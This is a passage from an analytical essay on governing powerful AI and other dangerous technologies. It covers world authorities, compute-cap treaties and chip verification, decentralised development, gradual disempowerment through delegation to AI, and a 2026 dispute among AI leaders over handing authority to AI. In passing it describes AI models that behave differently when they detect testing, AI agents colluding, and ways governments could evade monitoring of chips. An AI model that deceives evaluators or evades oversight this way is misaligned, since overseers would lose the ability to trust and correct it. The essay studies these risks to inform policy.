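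Konya and colleagues also want a public record of the "will of humanity", meaning what every person would prefer on reflection. They concede they don't know the right way to combine those preferences into one decision. Social choice theory suggests that no method will satisfy everyone, but an institution with an accepted voting rule can still act.

Gradual adoption works best for decisions that one institution can make alone, such as how a city uses AI or which embryo tests a country allows. For the most powerful AI, a few companies and governments matter most, and they have the most to lose if the public tells them to slow down. A government might still accept the result of a consultation if its rival ran the same one and also promised to be bound by it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI mediators could help countries agree on the text of a treaty. This would be a natural next step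 if both sides trusted whoever ran the mediator.

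## A world authority, enforced limits or no common control

If rival governments agreed on a treaty to restrain AI, someone would still have to enforce it. One option is to create an authority that no government could defy. A less drastic option is to enforce a few limits and leave governments independent in everything else. Some technologists dislike both ideas and would rather let many separate developers correct each other's mistakes.

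### A single authority at the top

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a world government, such as a democratic republic or a dictatorship, but it could also be a superintelligent machine or a moral code that nearly everyone followed and enforced on the rest. People under a singleton could still pursue many different goals, as they do in a liberal democracy.

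Any singleton could solve global coordination problems. In the two-state game, it could penalise either state for building a dangerous technology, so neither would need to fear the other. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because people have organised into ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nations and regional alliances. That trend has not been steady, though. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

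### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The main argument for something like a singleton is that technology may make any weaker form of control too dangerous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

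More exactly, the hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which would now be about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

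- **Limited preventive policing:** governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance:** the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems, particularly where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives:** many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

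Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that a real bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, because nobody knew this when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A black ball could also be a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first, or a profitable activity whose combined side effects ruin everyone.

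Moral enhancement that reached only some people would do little to protect against weapons that individuals could use. Nobody knows how many malicious people it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology that doesn't exist yet. If the number needed could be anywhere from one to a million, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely, halving the number of malicious people would lower the chance of devastation by only about 5 percentage points, because halving covers just 0.3 of one step.

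Bostrom therefore turns to policing and governance. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Dangers from states would instead require global governance strong enough to bind a country with powerful reasons to refuse. Some dangers would require both, because if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone.

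Even surveillance on this scale might fail. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt mass destruction whatever the punishment, which again means at least 8,000 people. If all of them had the means and one success was enough to devastate civilisation, officers would have to miss no more than about one attacker in 11,500 to have an even chance of stopping them all.

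Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that dangerous technologies have many antidotes besides global surveillance. Bostrom accepts this for particular dangers. He suggests, for instance, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. But he claims that only policing and governance together would protect against most black balls, including ones nobody has thought of.

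A bigger difficulty is that the hypothesis gives no date. "At some point" could mean next year or in ten thousand years, so we can't use it to decide when the protection would outweigh its drawbacks. Bostrom replies that waiting for a clear danger could be fatal, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread in days. He suggests governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. A later government could then switch it on for its own purposes, and Bostrom admits that building it early would make oppression more likely.

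### A tyranny without neighbours

*Stable totalitarianism*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes: competition from other countries, resistance at home, and the difficulty of replacing a leader who dies. A world government would have no foreign competitors. AI could help it find and crush resistance, and an AI system that kept pursuing a dead leader's goals could remove the problem of succession.

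The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out on Econlib (2005) that foreign rivals also make succession harder for a totalitarian state, because to keep up with freer countries it has to expose its future leaders to those countries' ideas. He concluded that movement towards world government was the great political danger.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more (Econlib, 2008). 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at less than 1 per cent. A 5 per cent risk spread evenly over ten centuries is about 0.5 per cent per century, so the two figures are closer than they look. Both are guesses, and 80,000 Hours also counts regimes that rule only part of the world. The risk could be much higher if the world deliberately built a powerful central authority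 that somebody could capture.

Even if a world authority stayed democratic, it might be no wiser than the people who ran it and voted for it. The *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that voters would know even less about a world government's policies than about their own country's, and that people harmed by those policies would have nowhere else to go.

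This objection is weak against an authority that only enforces agreements. Two states in a prisoner's dilemma already know they would both prefer restraint, so an enforcer doesn't have to be cleverer than they are. The objection is much stronger when the authority has to judge whether a technology is dangerous, because a mistake would apply everywhere and no other country's experience would reveal it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately preserve different societies within it. That would help only if the singleton let those societies try policies it believed were wrong.

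Creating a world authority by consent would require more collective capacity than humanity has ever shown, because nearly every government would have to give power to a body it could never overrule. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could in theory provide the same protection by force, but that superpower, not humanity, would then control the technologies. Nobody could undo the creation of a bad authority of either kind, although the authority could reverse its own ordinary mistakes if it noticed them and wanted to.

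### Limits without a world government

The physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants to forbid much less. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the worst dangers come from AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Developers could keep building systems that lack one of these properties, such as a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow. He expects such "Tool AI" to provide almost everything people want from AI.

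Because these properties are hard to measure, Aguirre adds a cap on computing power. No AI model could use more than 10²⁷ calculations in total, and none could run faster than 10²⁰ calculations a second. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would also need a licence based on evidence of safety, and would be liable for any harm their systems caused, even if the developers had not been careless. A single country could adopt the liability rules immediately, but the caps would eventually require an agreement that included at least the United States and China.

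The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and require approval for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times the proposed maximum. People could keep using existing models. The United States and China would run an executive council, which could admit other countries. If anyone tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions or disrupt the project by other means.

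Some politicians now support banning superintelligence. According to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026 that would do so and commit Britain to seeking an international ban. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced an American bill with prison sentences of up to 20 years, Scripps News reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down, a day after President Trump rejected international regulation of AI. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

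The American bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most tasks, or that could plan the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Regulators would struggle to apply either test before a model is trained. But they could count the calculations in a planned training run, so the treaty proposals rely on computing power even though it is only a rough guide to danger.

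### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides inspectors' work into locating computing power, checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that model test results are genuine. New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few companies make them. To find chips already sold, Scher and colleagues would use sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Anyone with more computing power in one place than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

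Chips could also help to prove where they are. Each can use a secret key to sign its reply to a message from a monitoring station. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Aguirre also describes chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence, much as a phone company can lock a stolen phone. Several governments could share the power to renew. Scher and colleagues are less confident in such methods because they think owners could get round them, so they would begin with inspectors on site.

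A government that wanted to cheat could hide some chips, send them to a country outside the treaty, or disguise training as ordinary use. It could also split the work among sites too small to be monitored. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, about half an H100's top speed at low precision, a site with 16 chips would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so one small site could not do much harm. But it would reach 10²², the level at which it needs approval, in about a week.

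Better algorithms would make cheating easier every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, training that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 123 in four years and 14 in six, few enough to escape monitoring. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary offices and eventually home computers.

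Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, though they call this controversial and normally a bad idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that governments might want to ban research that would undermine inspections, such as work on methods for training one model across scattered sites. According to Scher and colleagues, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the relevant research, so inspectors could interview them. Interviews would be far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera around their neck, but they would be less reassuring if AI systems can do the research themselves.

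Some strategists expect limits to come from threats instead of treaties. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It requires no common institution and very little agreement, but each government has to know what its rivals are building, and one that mistook an ordinary data centre for a dangerous one could start a war.

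### How long to wait

Control includes being able to revise a goal, so a good treaty needs a way to relax its limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed major treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when it would have achieved its purpose and could end. Finke recommends limiting AI training for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for continuing safely. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. A country could also withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because the fastest-built leading data centre so far took about four months.

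A five-year ban may be too short, since Scher and colleagues think that making superintelligence safe could take decades. Finke also acknowledges that companies could spend the time preparing to expand if they were confident the ban would expire. But a ban with no end date would give a few governments an excuse to keep a valuable technology from everyone else long after the danger had passed.

Ord gives a more ambitious reason for waiting. He proposes that humanity make itself safe and then reflect on what it wants, which he and the philosopher William MacAskill call the long reflection. It might take centuries, and until it was over humanity would do nothing irreversible, such as redesigning human nature. Hanson has objected that ordinary economic and cultural change is often irreversible too, so preventing it would require a powerful world government. He is right about the full version,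 but a more modest one would postpone only a few decisions, such as whether to build superintelligence or edit embryos for enhancement, and let ordinary change continue.

Aguirre argues that waiting has an advantage because a later generation could still enjoy the benefits of superintelligence, whereas nobody could undo a catastrophe. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so even if superintelligence could prevent every death, a ten-year delay would lead to about 600 million more deaths. A 10 per cent risk of human extinction, a figure that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, amounts to 800 million expected deaths among people alive today. A ten-year delay that removed this risk would therefore be worth it. A thirty-year delay would lead to 1.8 billion more deaths, so it would not be worth it unless we also count the future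 generations that extinction would prevent. The choice depends heavily on how much those generations matter and on whether researchers would use the time to make AI safer.

Enforced limits need far less agreement than a world state. A few governments and chip companies could start enforcing them, though they would have to keep going for as long as the danger lasted. In practice the US and Chinese governments would make the main decisions, and most of humanity would have a say only if those two chose to listen. They could lift a ban that proved unnecessary, but by then some people could have died waiting for a cure.

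### Leaving it to many developers

Transhumanists have usually worried more about the harm restrictions do. Max More proposed the proactionary principle in reply to the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. He objected that precaution ignores the harm people suffer by going without the technology. Under his principle, whoever wants a restriction bears the burden of proof and must rely on science instead of popular fears, count the benefits that would be lost, and keep the restriction in proportion to the risk. The principle doesn't rule out every ban, but it leaves most decisions to inventors and their customers.

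Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more selective approach in 2023. His "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over them. Examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools for checking claims online. Bostrom had already recommended in 2002 that people slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Buterin adds a strong preference for protection that doesn't depend on a central authority.

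Defensive acceleration also requires cooperation. Someone who installs an air filter also protects visitors who paid nothing for it, so private buyers will tend to spend too little. Governments or donors would have to make up the difference and decide which technologies count as defensive, which is difficult when a technology such as software that finds security flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

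The best argument for decentralisation is that independent actors limit one another's failures. Bostrom raises this point against his own idea of a singleton, a single top-level decision-maker for the world. If a country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, its rivals may overtake it, and reformers can copy what works elsewhere.

The sedative thalidomide is a good example. A West German company began selling it in 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. American families largely escaped because Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve it without better evidence. If a world regulator had approved the drug, they would have been exposed too. The case supports decentralisation better than it supports More's principle, since Kelsey was right to demand more proof.

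Suppose ten countries each have a 30 per cent chance of choosing the wrong policy on a new technology, and their mistakes are independent. A single world policy with the same error rate would be wrong everywhere 30 per cent of the time. If the countries choose separately, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million, so there would nearly always be a country with a better policy for the others to follow. Shared evidence would make their mistakes more alike, but separate choices would usually still help.

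The comparison reverses if, as with the ten AI teams earlier, one wrong choice can cause a catastrophe for everyone. A single policy still fails 30 per cent of the time, but at least one of ten separate policies fails 97 per cent of the time. Having separate policies also no longer helps people learn from others' mistakes if nobody survives those mistakes.

Defensive technology can reduce this danger if it arrives in time. Scher and colleagues doubt that it always will, because some weapons may be much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage at first. For example, AI could one day secure all important software, but it might be able to break into that software before anyone has finished fixing its flaws.

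Development might also not stay decentralised. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that no company today earns even 1 per cent of the world's income, but argues that advanced AI could concentrate power far more than this. If one developer pulled ahead of all the others, it could become a singleton that nobody had voted for.

Decentralised development therefore makes most sense for technologies whose harm stays local and shows up quickly, such as a brain implant that a surgeon can switch off. It makes least sense for an engineered pathogen that could cause a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down. Heritable genetic edits fall in between because they would spread slowly, which leaves time to stop making them, but nobody could recall those already passed on.

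Buterin himself has accepted the need for a way to slow AI in an emergency. In January 2025 he suggested that the largest AI computers should contain a chip that requires new signatures every week from three international bodies. By withholding their signatures, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, giving people time to prepare. This would work only if governments had agreed to install the chips before the emergency began.

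## Handing decisions to AI systems

A treaty, a world authority or an emergency brake on chips would leave people making the decisions. People could also let AI make some of these decisions, and have already begun to. How much control they lose depends on which decisions they hand over.

### Tasks, advice and goals

Under a rule that allows heritable gene editing only to prevent serious disease, a health ministry could use AI to search clinics' records for banned edits. The ministry would be delegating a task, because people have chosen the goal and can check whether the system finds offenders. The ministry could also ask an AI system for advice on whether to loosen the rule, and people would still decide on the goal. If a law let the system rewrite the rule whenever it judged a change to be best, the system would set the goal, and people's only remaining control would be the power to cancel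 the arrangement, if they still had it.

An AI system that advises a government can end up setting its goals without any change in the law. If a parliament accepts every recommendation from an AI system, the advice may be good, or the members may no longer understand it well enough to object. An auditor could find out which by slipping in a few deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many the members reject.

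### How much people already delegate

AI companies delegate much of their own work to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Claude models wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing. This figure covers writing code, not deciding what to build. But according to the filing, each Claude model also "directly accelerates development of the next", so this delegation speeds up the technology that people are trying to control.

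The public seems to use AI mostly for information and advice. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues (2025) classified a large sample of ChatGPT messages sent up to mid-2025. About 49 per cent asked for information or guidance, and 40 per cent asked the model to produce something, such as a letter or code.

The evidence that governments are handing decisions to AI systems is mostly anecdotal. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. A month later Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister, with responsibility for public procurement. Despite the title, Diella was given the task of awarding contracts under rules that people wrote, and the Albanian prime minister remained legally responsible for the system.

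### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that many small delegations could add up to a permanent loss of control, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because they need people's work, spending, taxes and consent.
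2. AI could supply nearly everything that these institutions now need from people.
3. Competition rewards those who replace people with AI.
4. Losing influence in the economy, culture or the state makes it harder to keep influence in the other two.
5. So people could permanently lose the power to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps even the means to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people does more to keep them in line than visible methods such as voting, strikes and boycotts. They think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs soldiers has to worry about whether they will obey. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, similarly argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that power has always rested on the cooperation of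 many people, and that autonomous weapons and taxes on data centres could end this.

People could lose leverage without becoming poorer. Labour receives about 60 per cent of US national income, so if a government taxed all income at the same rate, a general strike would cost it at least 60 per cent of its revenue. If AI made the economy ten times larger while total wages stayed the same, wages would fall to 6 per cent of income, and a strike would directly threaten only that share of revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that it could look like prosperity. In their worse scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

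### Did institutions serve people in the first place?

One objection from 2026 is that the first step is too optimistic. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for rich people and interest groups. Later researchers replied that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of those proposals, so the two groups usually won or lost together.

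If the objection is right, people have less to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and needing people's work can't have made governments very responsive. But institutions that already serve people badly are less likely to notice or resist a further loss of people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are somewhat aligned with people, and that AI could weaken this alignment.

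Their best evidence that a state's dependence on its citizens matters comes from "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It remained a democracy after it began producing oil in the 1970s, presumably because its democracy was already well established. That is encouraging for countries that enter the age of AI with strong courts and parliaments, but Norway isn't a full test because it still needs its workers and taxes them heavily.

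### Owning and voting without working

People might keep legal control of institutions that no longer need their labour. Shareholders own companies without working in them. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. On this view, humanity could stop working and live off its investments.

Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that ownership doesn't preserve power when technology is changing quickly. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, however, which suggests that ownership protects comfort better than influence. Ownership is also very unequal, so if control were proportional to ownership, most of humanity would have little control from the start.

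Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. When citizens live on government payments, leverage shifts from them to the government. Votes would still protect them if somebody enforced the results of elections. At present, that job falls to police officers and soldiers, who could refuse to back a coup.

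Engineers could train military AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, and these systems might refuse more reliably than frightened conscripts do. But anyone who can retrain the systems can remove the refusal. A country that automated its army would therefore need to divide control over training, for example by requiring a court and the legislature to approve any change. It seems possible for citizens to keep legal control of their government even when they no longer work, if the country makes such arrangements while the government still needs them.

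### Would the losses reinforce each other?

Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI systems. A law that requires human approval for certain decisions binds every company in a country equally, so none of them falls behind its domestic rivals, but they can still fall behind foreign ones. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits as stopgaps, because the more value is lost by obeying a limit, the more companies and countries gain by evading it.

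*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanism in scenarios of this kind, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption needs defending, because AI depends on chip factories, power grids and investors, and a society whose institutions were failing might be unable to keep them going. A defender could reply that AI-run companies could maintain their own supplies, but this would require far more automation of physical work than exists today.

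To show how a loss of influence spreads, Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which used its money to sway both governments and public attitudes for decades. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to fewer than 12 per cent now, after scientists, courts, journalists and voters pushed back. Institutions can therefore correct one another, but in this case the correction depended on people. Pushing back would have been much harder if AI systems owned by the industry had also written most of the research and the news.

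### Institutions that already think for people

People handed decisions to systems long before AI. A queue settles who goes next without anybody comparing people's needs, and a market price lets a baker respond to a bad harvest she has never heard of. Sandberg's *Law, Liberty and Leviathan* treats laws and institutions as tools that extend human thinking and solve problems too complex for individuals. He argues that people who accept this should also accept that software can extend thinking in the same way. AI could then strengthen institutions by making it easier to gather information, negotiate and keep agreements.

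Sandberg also warns that AI could make individual autonomy optional. Markets and laws have so far relied on the choices of individuals, but once AI does the thinking, those choices may no longer be needed to produce wealth. People might then lose their autonomy simply because nothing depended on it.

Sandberg, Holm and Fisher argue that protecting autonomy will require "second-order alignment". Ordinary alignment makes an AI system do what its user or developer intends. On one reading, second-order alignment also requires the whole arrangement of AI systems and institutions to leave people able to choose, object and change the rules. For example, a thousand AI systems might each do exactly what their own company intends, and so be aligned in the ordinary sense, but together make a market too fast and complicated for any regulator to follow or control.

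*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that better institutions can make a group of AI agents more capable without improving its purposes, so people need to keep legitimate authority over shared objectives, priorities and acceptable risks. Both proposals set a condition for delegation but do not provide anyone to enforce it.

### The case for letting AI decide

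The strongest reason to delegate more to AI is that governments are doing badly. AI already matches professional forecasters in some tournaments, can read every submission to a consultation, and doesn't face re-election. It might also be able to make promises that governments can't.

In the two-state game, each state does better by building the dangerous technology, whatever the other does. Suppose instead that each state hands the decision to a program that can read the other program's code. The program holds back if the other program is identical, and otherwise builds. If both states use it, each gets 3. If one state secretly switched to a program that always builds, the other state's program would build too, and the state that switched would get 1. Neither state gains by switching, so restraint can be stable even if they play the game only once. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz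 analysed this idea in 2004 and called it program equilibrium.

This is an advantage over human leaders, whose intentions nobody can read. But it works only if each state can confirm that the system is running the code the state has read and that no laboratory is outside the system's control, which again requires inspectors.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks considers a more ambitious idea, an AI "Leviathan" named after Thomas Hobbes's sovereign. Many AI agents, together with people who consent to be represented, would pool their power to restrain dangerous AI systems. Hendrycks lists drawbacks, including concentrated power, collusion among the agents and failure of the whole system at once. The Leviathan would be a singleton, or close to one, with the added problem that its AI members could think faster than the people they were supposed to represent.

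Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, objects to delegating decisions even to a benevolent AI. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone judged unable to make them, and holds that no reward could make up for losing autonomy. That claim seems too strong for particular decisions, since people willingly let a surgeon decide where to cut. The comparison is still useful. A court can end a conservatorship, as one did for the singer Britney Spears in 2021 after 13 years, but no court could end an AI's guardianship of all humanity unless people had kept one with authority over the AI.

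### Checking the AI and taking power back

Supporters of delegation often cite self-driving cars, which they say should be allowed to drive once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers. This argument is sound for tasks that AI repeats many times. If a system makes 3,000 independent decisions without a serious mistake, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below about one in 1,000. But a government that made one decision a year about a technology as important as superintelligence would need 3,000 years to collect the same evidence. Even a long record is less convincing when a model can distinguish tests from real use, because it may behave differently in each.

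An AI system's track record cannot show that it has the right goals when people disagree about what those goals are. Even if a system could perfectly predict how many deaths a ban on embryo editing would prevent or cause, citizens could still disagree about how much freedom to give up to prevent deaths.

When people delegate decisions to an AI system, being able to reverse the delegation matters more than proof that it will go well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone isn't disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. It defines disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence.

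Taking decisions back from an automated system can be slow, even when the system is much simpler than AI. From 2016 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to demand money from people on welfare. The calculation was unlawful, and in 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million. The reversal took about four years, although victims could complain, lawyers could sue and officials knew how to do the work another way.

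The last of those conditions may fail before the others. Krook expects people who hand over decisions to lose the skill of making them, and there is some evidence of this in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found growths fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed to the fall. A government could guard against such a loss by having people make a random share of decisions unaided, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot, but those decisions would be slower and sometimes worse.

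### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began arguing publicly about these questions in November 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI told an interviewer, "I want people to have the agency over the future." At a *New York Times* conference, he called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

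Three days later, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that Anthropic was the unnamed target. Her sources described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want AI to make decisions when lives or safety were at stake, but would want to stay in charge in many other cases, even if they made worse decisions.

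Amodei answered the same day. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post, in which he called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He argued that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", since people shouldn't give up self-determination even for better decisions. He said he had mixed views on automating particular tasks, and accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" while they sold similar products. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it.

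Altman's record is also mixed. *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026) reported in February that Altman ultimately wanted to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI system. The head of a leading AI company makes decisions that affect everyone, even though running a company is not the same as governing a society.

In public, both sides reject letting AI set humanity's goals, and both sell systems that take over more and more tasks. Amodei's distinction between setting goals and doing tasks is a good one, but it doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that handing over tasks will lead to AI setting the goals. He expects society, governments, companies and consumers each to decide part of what to automate. Gradual disempowerment would come about through such separate choices.

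Ball calls the expectation that human primacy will end "the silent consensus". In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving his own views and not OpenAI's, he imagines a company whose human managers only slow it down, so its owners have every reason to give up control. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that his remedies would restrict knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry, protecting human control by concentrating it.

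The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that no company has a better plan than a handover, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks people could stay in charge by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others, but not at the present rate of progress. The safety organisation Apollo Research wants AI companies to report to the government how much of their research and development they have already automated.
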